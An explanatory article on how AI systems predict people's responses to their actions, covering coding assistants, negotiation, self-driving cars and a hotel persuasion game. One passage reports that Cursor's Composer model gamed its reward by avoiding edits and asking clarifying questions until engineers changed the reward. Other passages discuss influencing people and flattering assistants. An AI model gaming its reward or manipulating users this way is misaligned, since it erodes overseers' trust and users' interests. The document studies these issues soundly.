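# Predicting how people respond to an AI's behaviour without modelling their minds

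## The problem and the three ways to approach it

An AI system that works alongside people changes what those people do. A driver brakes when a self-driving car moves into the lane ahead. A programmer stops to read code that an assistant suggests, then accepts it or keeps typing. To choose well among its actions, the system needs to account for how people will respond to each one. Engineers can build a model that predicts behaviour from records of past behaviour, or one that first estimates what a person wants and believes. They can also skip modelling the person and let the system learn by trial and error which actions turn out well.

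### Whether to interrupt

The code editor Cursor contains a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The editor can display the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key, or display nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. A bad suggestion breaks the programmer's concentration, but the programmer has to type more if the editor withholds a good one.

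The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices using a numerical score. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, here the open file, the position of the cursor and what the programmer did with the last suggestion. The *action* is what the AI does, here showing a particular suggestion or staying silent. The *AI policy* is the rule by which the AI chooses an action in each state. The *reward* is the score the designers assign to what happens. The *person's policy* is the programmer's own rule, which links everything they see and have in mind to what they do next.

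The AI has no access to most of what the programmer has in mind, but it can hope to learn the *response map*, the function from its own action or policy, together with the situation, to the probabilities of what the person does next. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 21 programmers reviewed their sessions with GitHub Copilot, a similar assistant, and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from twelve states. A model that used only the logs to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion was right 61.9% of the time. Adding the programmers' labels raised accuracy to 83.6%. Deployed assistants don't get those labels, so the second figure is better read as a measure of what the logs leave out than as a target.

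Jackson and his co-authors give a simplified reward in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. The response map gives the probability p that the programmer would accept a particular suggestion. Showing that suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25, so the assistant should show it when p exceeds 25%.

The designers chose the 25% threshold, but Mozannar and colleagues derive one from the programmer's time, by comparing how long a task takes with and without the suggestion. Under their assumptions, the assistant should stay silent if p is below the time spent waiting for and reading the suggestion, divided by the time saved by accepting it. The time saved is the time to write the code by hand minus the time to tidy up the accepted version. If there is no wait, and reading takes 3 seconds, writing 20 and tidying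 8, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. In practice, their best model explained only 13% of the variance in reading time, so they instead used the acceptance probability, which they could estimate.

Most assistants have more options than this. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, lists four kinds of action: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. In this account, silence has its own value because the assistant can keep watching and step in later. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) applies the same idea to a shop assistant that compares forecasts for five possible interventions, including "Hold", which means doing nothing.

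Predicting how people will respond is easy to confuse with achieving a good outcome or recognising someone's current state. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that negotiates on someone's behalf. The assistant may secure a good deal without having predicted the other side's replies correctly. It may also recognise that the other side is frustrated without being able to predict how they would respond to a concession.

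### Three approaches

Cursor's engineers chose *trial and error*. Their training method, policy gradient, varies the model's behaviour at random, records which suggestions programmers accept, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. Training produces an AI policy and nothing else that anyone can consult. The policy only specifies what to do in a given state, given the reward used in training. Jackson and his co-authors presume that the network internally estimates the chance of acceptance, but write that "we leave that up to the optimizer". If the company decides that an acceptance threshold of 40% is better than 25%, it has to train the model again.

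The advantage of learning from real users is that nobody has to model them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a later post on Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) observe that a training environment can reproduce the computer much more easily than the person using it, and that any model of the user introduces errors of its own. Learning from real users avoids those errors, but it also exposes those users to the experiments.

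A *direct predictor* is a model, fitted to observed behaviour, that estimates the response map without representing goals or beliefs. Mozannar and colleagues built one for Copilot from two weeks of logs covering 535 programmers and about 169,000 displayed suggestions. It estimates the probability that a programmer will accept a suggestion, using inputs that include the code, the suggestion, and the programmer's last few actions. A separate rule then hides suggestions whose probability is too low. When they replayed the logs, they found that the filter could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, and that programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. They say that only a study with users could show whether the filter helps programmers get more done.

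This approach stores a forecast for each pair of situation and action, separate from any view about which outcome is good. The designers can change the threshold or use a different reward without collecting new data. They can also predict what would probably happen if the assistant showed a shorter suggestion, provided the records contain enough short ones. The predictor does not explain why a programmer refuses a suggestion, and it needs the AI's action as an input to compare actions. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, forecast a user's next steps from a long record of screenshots and clicks. This predicts behaviour directly and is useful for anticipating needs, but a forecast of what the user will do anyway is not enough by itself to predict what an assistant's interruption would change.

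A *mental-state model* predicts behaviour by assuming that people pursue goals based on their beliefs, and by estimating those goals and beliefs. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, applies such a model to driving. It assumes that the human driver picks the manoeuvre with the highest total score on several weighted considerations, such as making progress, keeping to the lane and avoiding other cars. The robot estimates the weights from recorded driving, then predicts the human's response to its own plan by working out which manoeuvre would score highest for the human. The paper's direct predictor for the same task is a neural network that predicts the human's manoeuvre from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. With either method, the robot then searches for the plan with the highest reward for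 itself given the forecast, so the two methods differ only in how they produce the forecast.

For the interrupting assistant, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a related but looser approach. A language model reads screenshots and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence level, such as that the user needs to rent a suit for a friend's wedding (0.4). An assistant named Gumbo uses these statements to estimate the probability P that the user would find a suggestion valuable, the benefit B of the help, the loss F from a needless interruption and the loss M from a missed chance to help. It interrupts when P·B − (1 − P)·F > −P·M, or equivalently when P > F/(B + F + M). The rule judges each suggestion separately, and enough passed that the designers limited suggestions to one a minute.

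Gumbo's P is the chance that help is worth having, whereas the Copilot filter estimates the chance that a programmer presses a key to accept it. These can differ because people sometimes accept help that isn't useful. A mental-state model can at least represent this difference, since it includes an estimate of the person's goals. It can also forecast behaviour in a situation nobody has recorded, by working out what someone with those goals would do. Both advantages depend on the model's assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. If those assumptions have the wrong form, more data will not remove the error, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*.

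### Whose behaviour produced the records

The approaches also differ in the data they can use. *On-policy data* are records of people responding to the AI policy under study. *Off-policy data* are records of people responding to some other behaviour, such as that of an earlier version of the AI, a different product or another person. The same records can be either, depending on the policy under study. For example, last month's log of responses to Tab is on-policy for last month's model but off-policy for this month's.

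The form of policy gradient Cursor uses estimates how the average reward of the current policy would change, so it needs on-policy data, meaning actions drawn from that policy. Each update makes the existing log stale. Jackson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that they needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and gather responses for the next step. For Composer, the full cycle takes about five hours. Few organisations have enough users to gather new data this quickly after each update.

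A direct predictor or a mental-state model can start from off-policy data because it learns about the person. But once the AI acts on the forecasts, its behaviour changes, and people begin responding to things that were rare or absent in the records. This change between fitting and use is called a *policy shift*. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct predictor that is vulnerable to this shift despite its high test score. The predictor, a small neural network fitted to 66,329 logged interactions at a large technology company, reached 92.2% accuracy on a balanced test set. Among its most important inputs was the version number of the programmer's editor. The company would not disclose which language model had produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that editor versions and model versions are linked. The editor's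 version number therefore partly stands in for the AI's own behaviour, and the next release will have a number that was not in the training data.

Filtering also leaves a gap in the records. When an assistant shows a poor suggestion, the log records the rejection, but when it shows nothing, the log has no sign of whether the user needed help. Tang and colleagues call this problem selective feedback. If a predictor hides a class of suggestions by mistake, the new log contains no acceptances that could correct it. On-policy data alone do not fix this. In Swamy and colleagues' driving simulations, a direct predictor kept failing even with on-policy data because the robot never tried the merge that would have drawn the missing response.

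### What "black box" refers to

Engineers often call a direct predictor a black-box model of the person. The term comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of systems from measurements of their inputs and outputs, and it describes how much the modeller assumes about a system's inner structure. Swamy and colleagues call their mental-state model a "gray box" because it fixes part of that structure in advance and fits the rest to data. Fitting a black-box model to programmers doesn't imply that they lack intentions. The fitted network may even track something like intention if that helps to predict the next keystroke, but the modeller hasn't built this in and can't count on finding it.

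Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of the driving study, gave the contrast between the two ways of modelling people much of its present form. Her 2019 slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, set "Humans as black-box policies" beside "Humans as intent-driven agents". She draws all conceivable policies as a large region and human beings as a small part of it. A learner that assumes nothing must find that part from data alone. Assuming that people have intentions gives the learner a much smaller region to search, but it does badly if real people lie outside that region. Dragan wants some such assumption because learning about people from scratch takes too much data, according to the abstract of a closely related talk, *An Optimization-Based Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*. She proposes that people have intentions and pursue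 them in an approximately rational way. Which assumption is right remains open, and her slides list ways in which people depart from rationality.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of its input-output behaviour, complete enough to predict what it does in any circumstances. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the algorithm's parts mean, such as which module holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Each kind leaves the next underdetermined, because many algorithms can produce the same behaviour and the parts of one algorithm can be labelled in many ways. Armstrong argues that preferring simple explanations helps a good deal in inferring the algorithm from behaviour but fails in labelling its parts,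 which requires assumptions about what counts as a preference.

Suppose a programmer rejects every suggestion from an AI assistant on Friday afternoons. Either tiredness or distrust of the assistant could explain this. A direct predictor can forecast next Friday's rejections without identifying which is the cause. The cause matters when the assistant does something new. For example, attaching a test result to each suggestion might win over a distrustful programmer but only burden a tired one. By Armstrong's argument, even a complete response map that included every new behaviour would not determine what the programmer wants.

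### Why alignment research takes an interest

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of an AI's effect depends on how people respond to it. For example, a code suggestion doesn't change a program until someone accepts it. In Dragan's slides, the utility a robot maximises depends on its own policy when it is alone, and also on people's policy when it is among them. In the abstract of a 2020 talk, *Optimizing for coordination with people*, she describes human behaviour as "sometimes strategic, often irrational, and nearly always influenceable". Someone who can forecast how people respond to each action can also choose actions that influence them, whether or not they would want that.

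The other reason is that people supply the goals. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a "reward model" learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts human preferences at the centre of this process, as both the thing to be modelled and the source of the data. But developers only observe behaviour, in this case which of two answers a person picked. Dragan's slides treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even pressing a stop button as human actions, and interpret them all by assuming that people are more likely to choose what they value more. Under that assumption, the reward model's score is an estimate of what someone values, rather than just a forecast of which answer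 a rater will pick.

If feedback is a response, an AI can affect it in ways other than doing better work. The reward for Cursor's model Composer depended partly on the edits it made to users' code. The model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Some of those questions were presumably worth asking, but nothing in the reward limited this shift away from editing, and the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

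## Stating what is to be predicted

Suppose an assistant negotiates on someone's behalf and must choose between conceding an item and restating its offer with a justification. Its designers can use records of many past negotiations between people to calculate how often the other side accepted after a negotiator chose to concede. But the assistant needs to predict how often the other side would accept if the assistant conceded, including in negotiations where a person would have restated the offer.

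Jiang and Wang audited published evaluations and found only two that test such a forecast on real people. They write the two numbers as follows. Let h be the history of the interaction, a the next move and Y the other person's response. P(Y | h, a) is the probability of Y among records in which the history was h and someone chose a. P(Y | h, do(a)) is the probability of Y if the AI sets the move to a. An AI choosing its next move needs P(Y | h, do(a)). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It marks a as an *assigned action*, one that the AI or an experimenter sets, rather than one that people in the records chose for their own reasons.

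### An example in which conceding achieves nothing

Suppose half of all negotiations are warm and half are cold. Negotiators concede in 80% of warm ones and 20% of cold ones, and otherwise restate their offer. The other side accepts 80% of the time in warm negotiations and 20% of the time in cold ones, whatever the move. On average, 100 such negotiations would turn out like this:

| Mood | Accepted after a concession | Accepted after a restated offer |
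|---|---|---|
| Warm (50) | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Cold (50) | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All (100) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Records that omit the mood show only the bottom row, where conceding seems to double the chance of acceptance. But if the assistant conceded in all 100 negotiations, the other side would accept in 40 of the 50 warm ones and 10 of the 50 cold ones, or 50% overall. Restating the offer every time would also give 50%, so anyone who relied on these records would give items away without making acceptance more likely. The recorded rate for conceding and the 50% use the same acceptance rates for each mood but weight them differently. Of the recorded concessions, 80% took place in warm negotiations, so the recorded rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. An assistant that conceded regardless of mood would do so equally often in warm and cold negotiations, so the rate would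 be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

More records of the same kind don't correct the forecasts, and testing the forecasts against such records favours the worse predictor. On new records, a predictor that forecasts 68% and 32% for the two moves has an average squared error of about 0.22, against 0.25 for one that forecasts 50% for both. If the assistant instead picks each move by tossing a coin, the first predictor's error rises to 0.28 and the second's stays at 0.25. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict the results of actions, describes the general problem: when a hidden cause affects both the recorded choice and the outcome, a model can fit the logs by attributing the outcome to the wrong variable, and its prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake.

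A mental-state model fitted to the same records would make the same wrong forecast if it explained the acceptances by inferring that the other side highly values the conceded items.

### When records are enough

Jiang and Wang give three conditions for using recorded actions to forecast responses to assigned ones. The history must capture the relevant *confounders*, meaning whatever affected both the choice of action and the response. The action must be well defined, and the data must cover it.

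In the example, mood is the confounder. If the transcript reveals the mood, a predictor that reads the transcript will correctly forecast 80% in warm negotiations and 20% in cold ones for either move. The history can leave out other influences on the response, provided they did not also influence the choice of move. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state this requirement in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* as the logged action carrying no information about the world beyond what the history already contains. Choosing actions at random guarantees this. An AI's own logs can also satisfy it, because an assistant chooses based on its inputs, and its designers can store all of them. A human negotiator's transcript may not, because the negotiator also hears a tone of voice that the transcript leaves out.

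*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that an ordinary predictive model fitted to logged actions can learn the effects of assigned actions without special causal methods, provided that the model has the full state, there is no hidden common cause, and the data have enough coverage.

The word "concession" covers anything from a token gesture to half the deal. The recorded acceptance rate averages over whatever mixture negotiators offered, so it is not a forecast for the particular concession the assistant is considering. Defining the action more narrowly solves this but reduces coverage, because there are fewer records of each action.

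Even an enormous dataset can have few examples of some actions and outcomes, because people avoid them. Recorded driving, for example, consists almost entirely of trips that ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects models that generate video of the road ahead, given the current view and the path the car will take. The researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real crashes and started each model half a second before impact. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases, compared with 86% for a model that the researchers had also trained on accident footage. That model generated false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for the others. When Vista and GEM failed to generate a crash, it was most often because they made the filming car leave the path that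 the researchers had specified, so they were no longer predicting the consequences of the assigned action.

Even when all three conditions are met, the forecast is about what would happen in situations like this one. Zhang and colleagues stress that what would have happened in an episode that is already over is a separate question, because the outcome is evidence about that episode. If the other side has just refused a restated offer, the negotiation was probably cold, so the chance that a concession would have worked is below 50%.

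### From one action to a planned sequence

An AI that plans several moves ahead needs to predict the response to the whole sequence, not just to each move separately. Suppose the assistant plans to restate its offer and, if the other side refuses, to concede. Each move on its own has a 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 75% if the outcomes were independent. But the mood carries over from one move to the next. The chance that at least one succeeds is 96% in warm negotiations and 36% in cold ones, for an average of 66%.

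If the history h captures the confounders at every step, the probability of responses y₁ and y₂ to assigned moves a₁ and a₂ is P(y₁ | h, a₁) × P(y₂ | h, a₁, y₁, a₂). This product keeps the terms for how people respond as they were in the records and leaves out the terms for how negotiators chose their moves. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) treats such plans formally in this way, using causal graphs.

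The first term contains a₁ but not a₂ because the person responding to the first move has not yet seen the second. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023), a paper on planning for automated cars, calls this requirement "causal consistency". If two plans are identical up to some stage, the forecasts for other drivers must also be identical up to that stage. Popular driving models have violated this requirement.

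### The dispute in automated driving

If a self-driving car forecasts the surrounding traffic without taking its own plan into account, it is in effect assuming that nobody will react to what it does. In dense traffic no gap then looks safe, so the car waits indefinitely. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by giving the predictor one car's future path as an additional input. During training this was the path a recorded car went on to follow, and in use it would be a plan the car is considering. In tests on over 8 million pairs of vehicles, the extra input reduced the error in the predicted paths of other cars by about 10%.

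Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, objected that a recorded path is evidence about the other drivers. People choose their paths moment by moment in response to traffic, so someone who sped through a junction often did so because the other car was already giving way. A model that receives the whole path at once can learn to associate speeding through with others yielding. It will then forecast yielding whenever a planner proposes to speed through, as if the other drivers knew the plan in advance.

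They illustrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from where their paths cross, approaching at 8 and 5 metres per second. A standard formula for driver behaviour normally controls both cars, and the slower one tends to yield. The researchers considered a plan in which the slower car accelerates hard instead. In the conditional forecast, the faster car always yields and the two never collide. When the researchers ran the plan, the faster car did not always yield, and when it did, it began braking much later than forecast. They proposed *interventional behaviour prediction*, which treats the plan as assigned and therefore bases the forecast for each moment only on the part of the plan already carried out.

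To look for the problem in real data, Tang and colleagues tested an existing predictor, Trajectron++, on recorded drives. They divided the car's path over the next six seconds into three two-second parts and calculated how much each part improved the forecast of other road users over the first two seconds. The last four seconds should have contributed nothing, but they supplied nearly two fifths of the improvement in average position error. Blocking the input that leaked the later path cut their contribution to roughly zero, but it also reduced the model's improvement on a likelihood-based accuracy score, relative to a version with no access to the path, from 13.4% to 4.8%. A benchmark that used this score on recorded drives would therefore rank the faulty model higher. The average contributions were small and varied widely between scenes, and recorded data could not show how often the leak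 would cause an accident.

*MotionLM* (2023), from the self-driving company Waymo, found the same pattern in a model that generates everyone's movements in half-second steps. Its designers could overwrite one car's movement at each step, so that the others responded only to what had already happened. This improved a precision score for the other road users by 3.7%, compared with 8.2% when the designers revealed the car's whole path in advance. The paper attributes the extra gain largely to forecasts that make no sense as reactions. For example, when one car is stopped behind another in the records, the car behind usually moves because the one in front has moved. If an automated car is behind and plans to drive forward, a model shown its path in advance can forecast that the car in front will move too, so a plan that would cause a rear-end collision looks safe.

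Hiding the later part of the plan does not remove other confounders. Tolstaya and colleagues describe two cars in parallel lanes that slowed together because a traffic light had changed, and acknowledge that their model could not distinguish this from one car influencing the other. A step-by-step model can make a similar mistake if it treats the first car's braking as evidence of a changing light and so predicts that the second car will slow a moment later. The MotionLM paper therefore claims to approximate an intervention only where there are no confounders.

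Drivers do anticipate one another, which *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) gives as a reason to supply the predictor with the car's entire planned path. This is a reasonable argument, but drivers anticipate from what they can see, such as an indicator light or a car edging towards the line. A step-by-step forecast can include those cues, and it needs the rest of the plan only if the car somehow announces it.

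*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses the step-by-step method to forecast how traffic would react to five candidate manoeuvres. It overwrites its own car's movements in a model similar to MotionLM. The paper calls this "exact conditioning", but in the terms used here it is an intervention, because the later part of the plan never alters the forecast for earlier moments. Forecasts that ignored the plan did just as well on a general set of difficult simulated scenarios, but in 30 lane-change scenarios they lowered the driving score by 4.4 points, mainly because the car made less progress.

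The planner then adjusts each manoeuvre without making a new forecast, with a penalty for straying from the original path. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car carried out a different action from the one the forecast was made for. It made more progress, but a safety score based on time to collision fell by 6.3 points on the general set and 6.7 on the lane changes.

Imposing a path on one vehicle can also expose faults in a model that normally moves every vehicle itself. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) made one car in a traffic model follow the path it had taken in real life, in 4,393 recorded scenarios. In about a quarter of them, the realism score fell by more than 0.05, the gap between this model and the top model in a public ranking. In one case the car stopped at a yellow light, as it had in reality, and the simulated car behind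 drove into it. The real drivers had coped with these paths, so the model was at fault. Schofield and colleagues propose imposing recorded movements on randomly chosen vehicles during training, so that the model learns to work around vehicles it does not control.

### A policy that people get to know

People who use an AI repeatedly learn what it tends to do, and this changes how they respond to each action. Suppose half of a user's drafts are good. A candid assistant praises 90% of the good drafts and 10% of the weak ones, so a draft it praises has a 90% chance of being good. The user learns to send praised drafts without checking them. If an assistant praises everything, a praised draft has only a 50% chance of being good, the same as any other draft. A user who switches to this assistant from the candid one will at first keep sending praised drafts unchecked. After a few weak drafts embarrass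 them, they will start checking, even if the assistant gives the same praise to the same draft.

Randomisation does not solve this. If the designers of the candid assistant added unearned praise to a few randomly chosen conversations, they would correctly measure the response to one flattering message but would still be wrong about an assistant that always flatters, because a few messages would not teach users to discount praise. Economists raise a similar objection to forecasts of how the public will respond to a new government policy.

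In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of adaptation in a driving game. Their automated car tried to slow people down, for example by moving in front of them. It used a fixed mental-state model, which assumed that the human driver maximises the score shown on the screen, and it treated every encounter as new. The 45 online participants and 10 people at a driving simulator each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car could get people to yield at first, but by the end the online participants passed it significantly more often, and those at the simulator got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. The simulator drivers had practised without the car until they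 scored at expert level, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the change. The study measured the decline in the car's influence, not its forecast error, but a model that makes the same forecast for the first and last encounters must be wrong about at least one of them if people's behaviour has changed.

A direct predictor could in principle handle adaptation one action at a time, if the history h included everything the person had experienced with the AI. The policy would then affect the person's responses mainly through the histories it produces. The predictor would need records that follow the same people over many encounters, including some who have lived with a policy like the one under consideration long enough to adapt to it.

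## Training a direct predictor

To build a direct predictor, a team must choose which response to forecast and how to represent the AI's behaviour as an input. It then needs records in which that behaviour varies, a fitting procedure, and a test on people and AI policies excluded from the fitting. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023; journal version 2025), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues took all these steps using 87,204 decisions by 245 players of a mobile game about booking hotels.

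### The hotel game

In each round, a bot playing a travel agent receives seven Booking.com reviews of one hotel, with their scores. It sends the player the text of one review without the score, and the player either books the hotel or stays at home. A hotel counts as good if its seven scores average at least 8 out of 10, and about half of the 1,068 hotels are good. The player earns a point for booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and learns the result before the next round. The bot gains whenever the player books. Players repeat the ten-round game against the same bot until they reach a target of between 8 and 10 points, then move on to the next of six bots.

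Each bot follows a fixed rule that players aren't told. One always sends the most favourable review. Another sends the most favourable review of a good hotel and the least favourable review of a bad one. A third sends the most favourable review if the player booked last time, and otherwise one with a score close to the average. The first two resemble the flattering and candid assistants described earlier, so players should respond differently to the same praise depending on their experience with the bot.

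### The response and the inputs

The predictor forecasts whether the player will book or stay at home in a given round. Each round has one clear outcome, and the bot's success depends on it. The predictor doesn't directly forecast how many bookings a bot would win over a whole game. That would require running the bot's rule with the predictor in place of the player and feeding each predicted decision back into the history. Shapira and colleagues tested only forecasts made from real histories, so errors could not build up from one round to the next.

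A predictor can take the AI's next action as input, which in this game is the review the bot sends. For a self-driving car, the input may be a whole plan, but the model may then predict other drivers' responses as if they already knew the later part of it. Engineers could also supply a description of the policy, such as an encoding of the bot's rule, but a network trained on only six rules has only six examples from which to learn how responses vary with the rule. They could instead let the policy enter only through the interaction history, which is how players themselves learn about it.

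Shapira and colleagues gave the predictor the next action and the history together, without a label for the bot, which would have been useless for bots not in the training data. They described each review with 36 yes-or-no features, such as whether it praises the staff or complains about the price. These features worked better than numerical representations of the text from two language models. The other inputs were the player's last decision and its outcome, the points scored and rounds played so far, and the player's reaction time. The reaction time for the current round isn't available until after the bot has chosen a review, so a predictor built to guide that choice would have to leave it out.

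### Varying the AI policies

The bots' rules are small decision trees with at most two levels of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hotel is good or whether the player booked last time. There are 1,179 such rules. Shapira and colleagues picked twelve that behave differently and split them into two groups of six, aiming for a large difference between the groups. The first group played against 210 people, who made 71,579 decisions, and the second played against 35 people, who made 15,625. The task is to predict how people respond to the second group using records of how people responded to the first.

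A bot chooses its review using only the hotel's scores and the game so far, so its choice carries no hidden information about the player's mood, unlike the human negotiators' concessions in the earlier example. The bots' actions are assigned, and the remaining difficulty is coverage, since six rules are a small sample of 1,179.

People who downloaded the app up to November 2022 met the first group of bots, and later players met the second, so any difference between the groups of bots is hard to separate from differences between earlier and later players. The records also include only people who beat all six of their bots, which leaves out anyone who lost patience with a misleading travel agent and deleted the app. For a real travel site, that would be one of the most important responses to predict.

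### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The usual way to fit such a model is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model's parameters to make the recorded responses as probable as possible. Let pₜ be the forecast probability that the player books in round t, and let yₜ be 1 if they booked and 0 if they didn't. The procedure maximises the sum, over all recorded rounds, of

yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ).

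With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% contributes −0.22 if the player books and −1.61 if the player stays at home, so confident mistakes lower the total a lot. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the forecasts approach the true frequency of booking for each combination of inputs.

Every record counts equally in this sum, so an input that matters in only a few records has little effect on the total. A predictor can therefore score well overall while nearly ignoring which AI the person is dealing with. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 42 people played a repeated game of cooperation with five chatbots, each with a different personality. People cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable chatbot and 54.5% with the extraverted one. Eight language models, given the conversations and earlier decisions, forecast 64.5% and 63.1% on average.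 Their average error over all five chatbots was close to zero. Nobody had fitted these models to the game, so the result isn't a failure of maximum likelihood, but it is a good reason to compare forecasts with behaviour separately for each AI policy.

### Holding out whole policies and whole people

If engineers set aside random rounds for testing, the model will have trained on other rounds from the same games. It can then predict well by learning one player's habits or one bot's pattern, neither of which will help it predict how a new player responds to a new bot. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested on the second group, where both the bots and the people were new.

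They needed a similar test earlier, to choose settings such as the size of the network without using the second group. They set aside a fifth of the first group's players and fitted each candidate model only to the remaining players' games against four of the six bots. They then tested the candidates on the first group's other games, which involved new players, new bots or both. Choosing settings by accuracy on familiar bots might have produced a network too closely fitted to those bots.

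However, the same 1,068 hotels appeared in both groups, so the predictor's training data often included other people's responses to the same review.

### What the predictor achieved

The main model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the rounds in order and keeps a running summary of them. It carries part of this summary from game to game, so it can adjust to a player over time. Its accuracy on the second group was 82.6%. The table compares it with other models, with and without the simulated players described below.

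| Model | Human records only | With simulated players added |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| Transformer | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Majority response to the same review | 77.4% | – |

The last row is a baseline that ignores the bot and the history, and predicts whatever most players in the first group did when they saw the same review. The review alone is therefore enough to achieve most of the recurrent network's accuracy. Learning about the course of the game and the player added about five percentage points. With unfamiliar hotels, this baseline would have no data to predict from, and the other models would presumably do worse too.

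Shapira and colleagues measured the effect of the policy shift by fitting the network to 34 players at a time. Accuracy was 81.8% when those players had faced the second group of bots, which made the data on-policy, and 80.2% when they had faced the first group. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, since some of the gap may come from differences between earlier and later players. Training on all 210 off-policy players gave 82.6%, so in this game a large amount of off-policy data was at least as useful as a small amount of on-policy data. However, the two groups of bots had a lot in common, since they all chose from the same kinds of review using the same few questions.

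The gain from simulated players looks larger on hard cases. The researchers trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting points and called a decision hard if the copies disagreed about it. For the recurrent network fitted to human records, 15% of decisions were hard. Adding simulated players raised accuracy on them from 53.7% to 60.8%, enough to account for nearly all of the one-point gain overall. Selecting cases this way exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because they are the ones on which the original network was unsure. Even the majority baseline reached 56.1% on them. On the decisions that were hard for the network trained *with* simulated players, the gain was smaller, from 53.8% to 58.1%.

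### Simulated players and their assumptions

A simulated player costs almost nothing, so it can meet bots that no person in the records has met. Each one faces six rules drawn at random from all 1,179, and plays each bot until it scores at least 9 out of 10. In every round, it picks one of the following ways to decide:

- *Trustful*: book if the bot's recent reviews matched how the hotels turned out.
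- *Language-based*: book if a language model, reading the review, would score the hotel at 8 or more.
- *Random*: toss a coin.
- *Oracle*: make the right decision.

The first three start with a probability of one third each, and the oracle starts with zero. After each round, the simulation multiplies the first three probabilities by random factors that are usually slightly below one, and adds the lost probability to the oracle's. With the settings that worked best, the first three lose about 0.45% of their value per round on average, so the oracle's probability is about 4% after ten rounds. This makes the simulated player better at the game over time, whichever bot it faces.

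Shapira and colleagues thus put assumptions about people back into a direct predictor. The trustful rule amounts to a belief about whether the bot is reliable. The oracle's growing share reflects the assumption that people want points and get better at earning them. The network doesn't represent these goals and beliefs, but the records it learns from would be different without them. The oracle also requires someone to know which decision is right for the player. In a game, the scoring rule determines the right decision, but few real products have anything comparable.

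Some of these assumptions matter. When the researchers stopped the simulated players from improving over time, those players no longer raised the predictor's accuracy. Real players did improve with practice against both groups of bots. But a simulation that used only the language-based rule and the oracle produced a worse predictor than the full mixture, even though it better matched how people's choices depend on recent rounds (a correlation of 0.79 against 0.65). The researchers suspect that the random choices make the network more robust, in which case part of the benefit has little to do with psychology.

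Simulated players can supplement human records but are a poor replacement for them. A recurrent network trained on simulated players alone reached 78.6%, barely above the majority baseline. Adding one simulated player per human gave about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of human players would have given.

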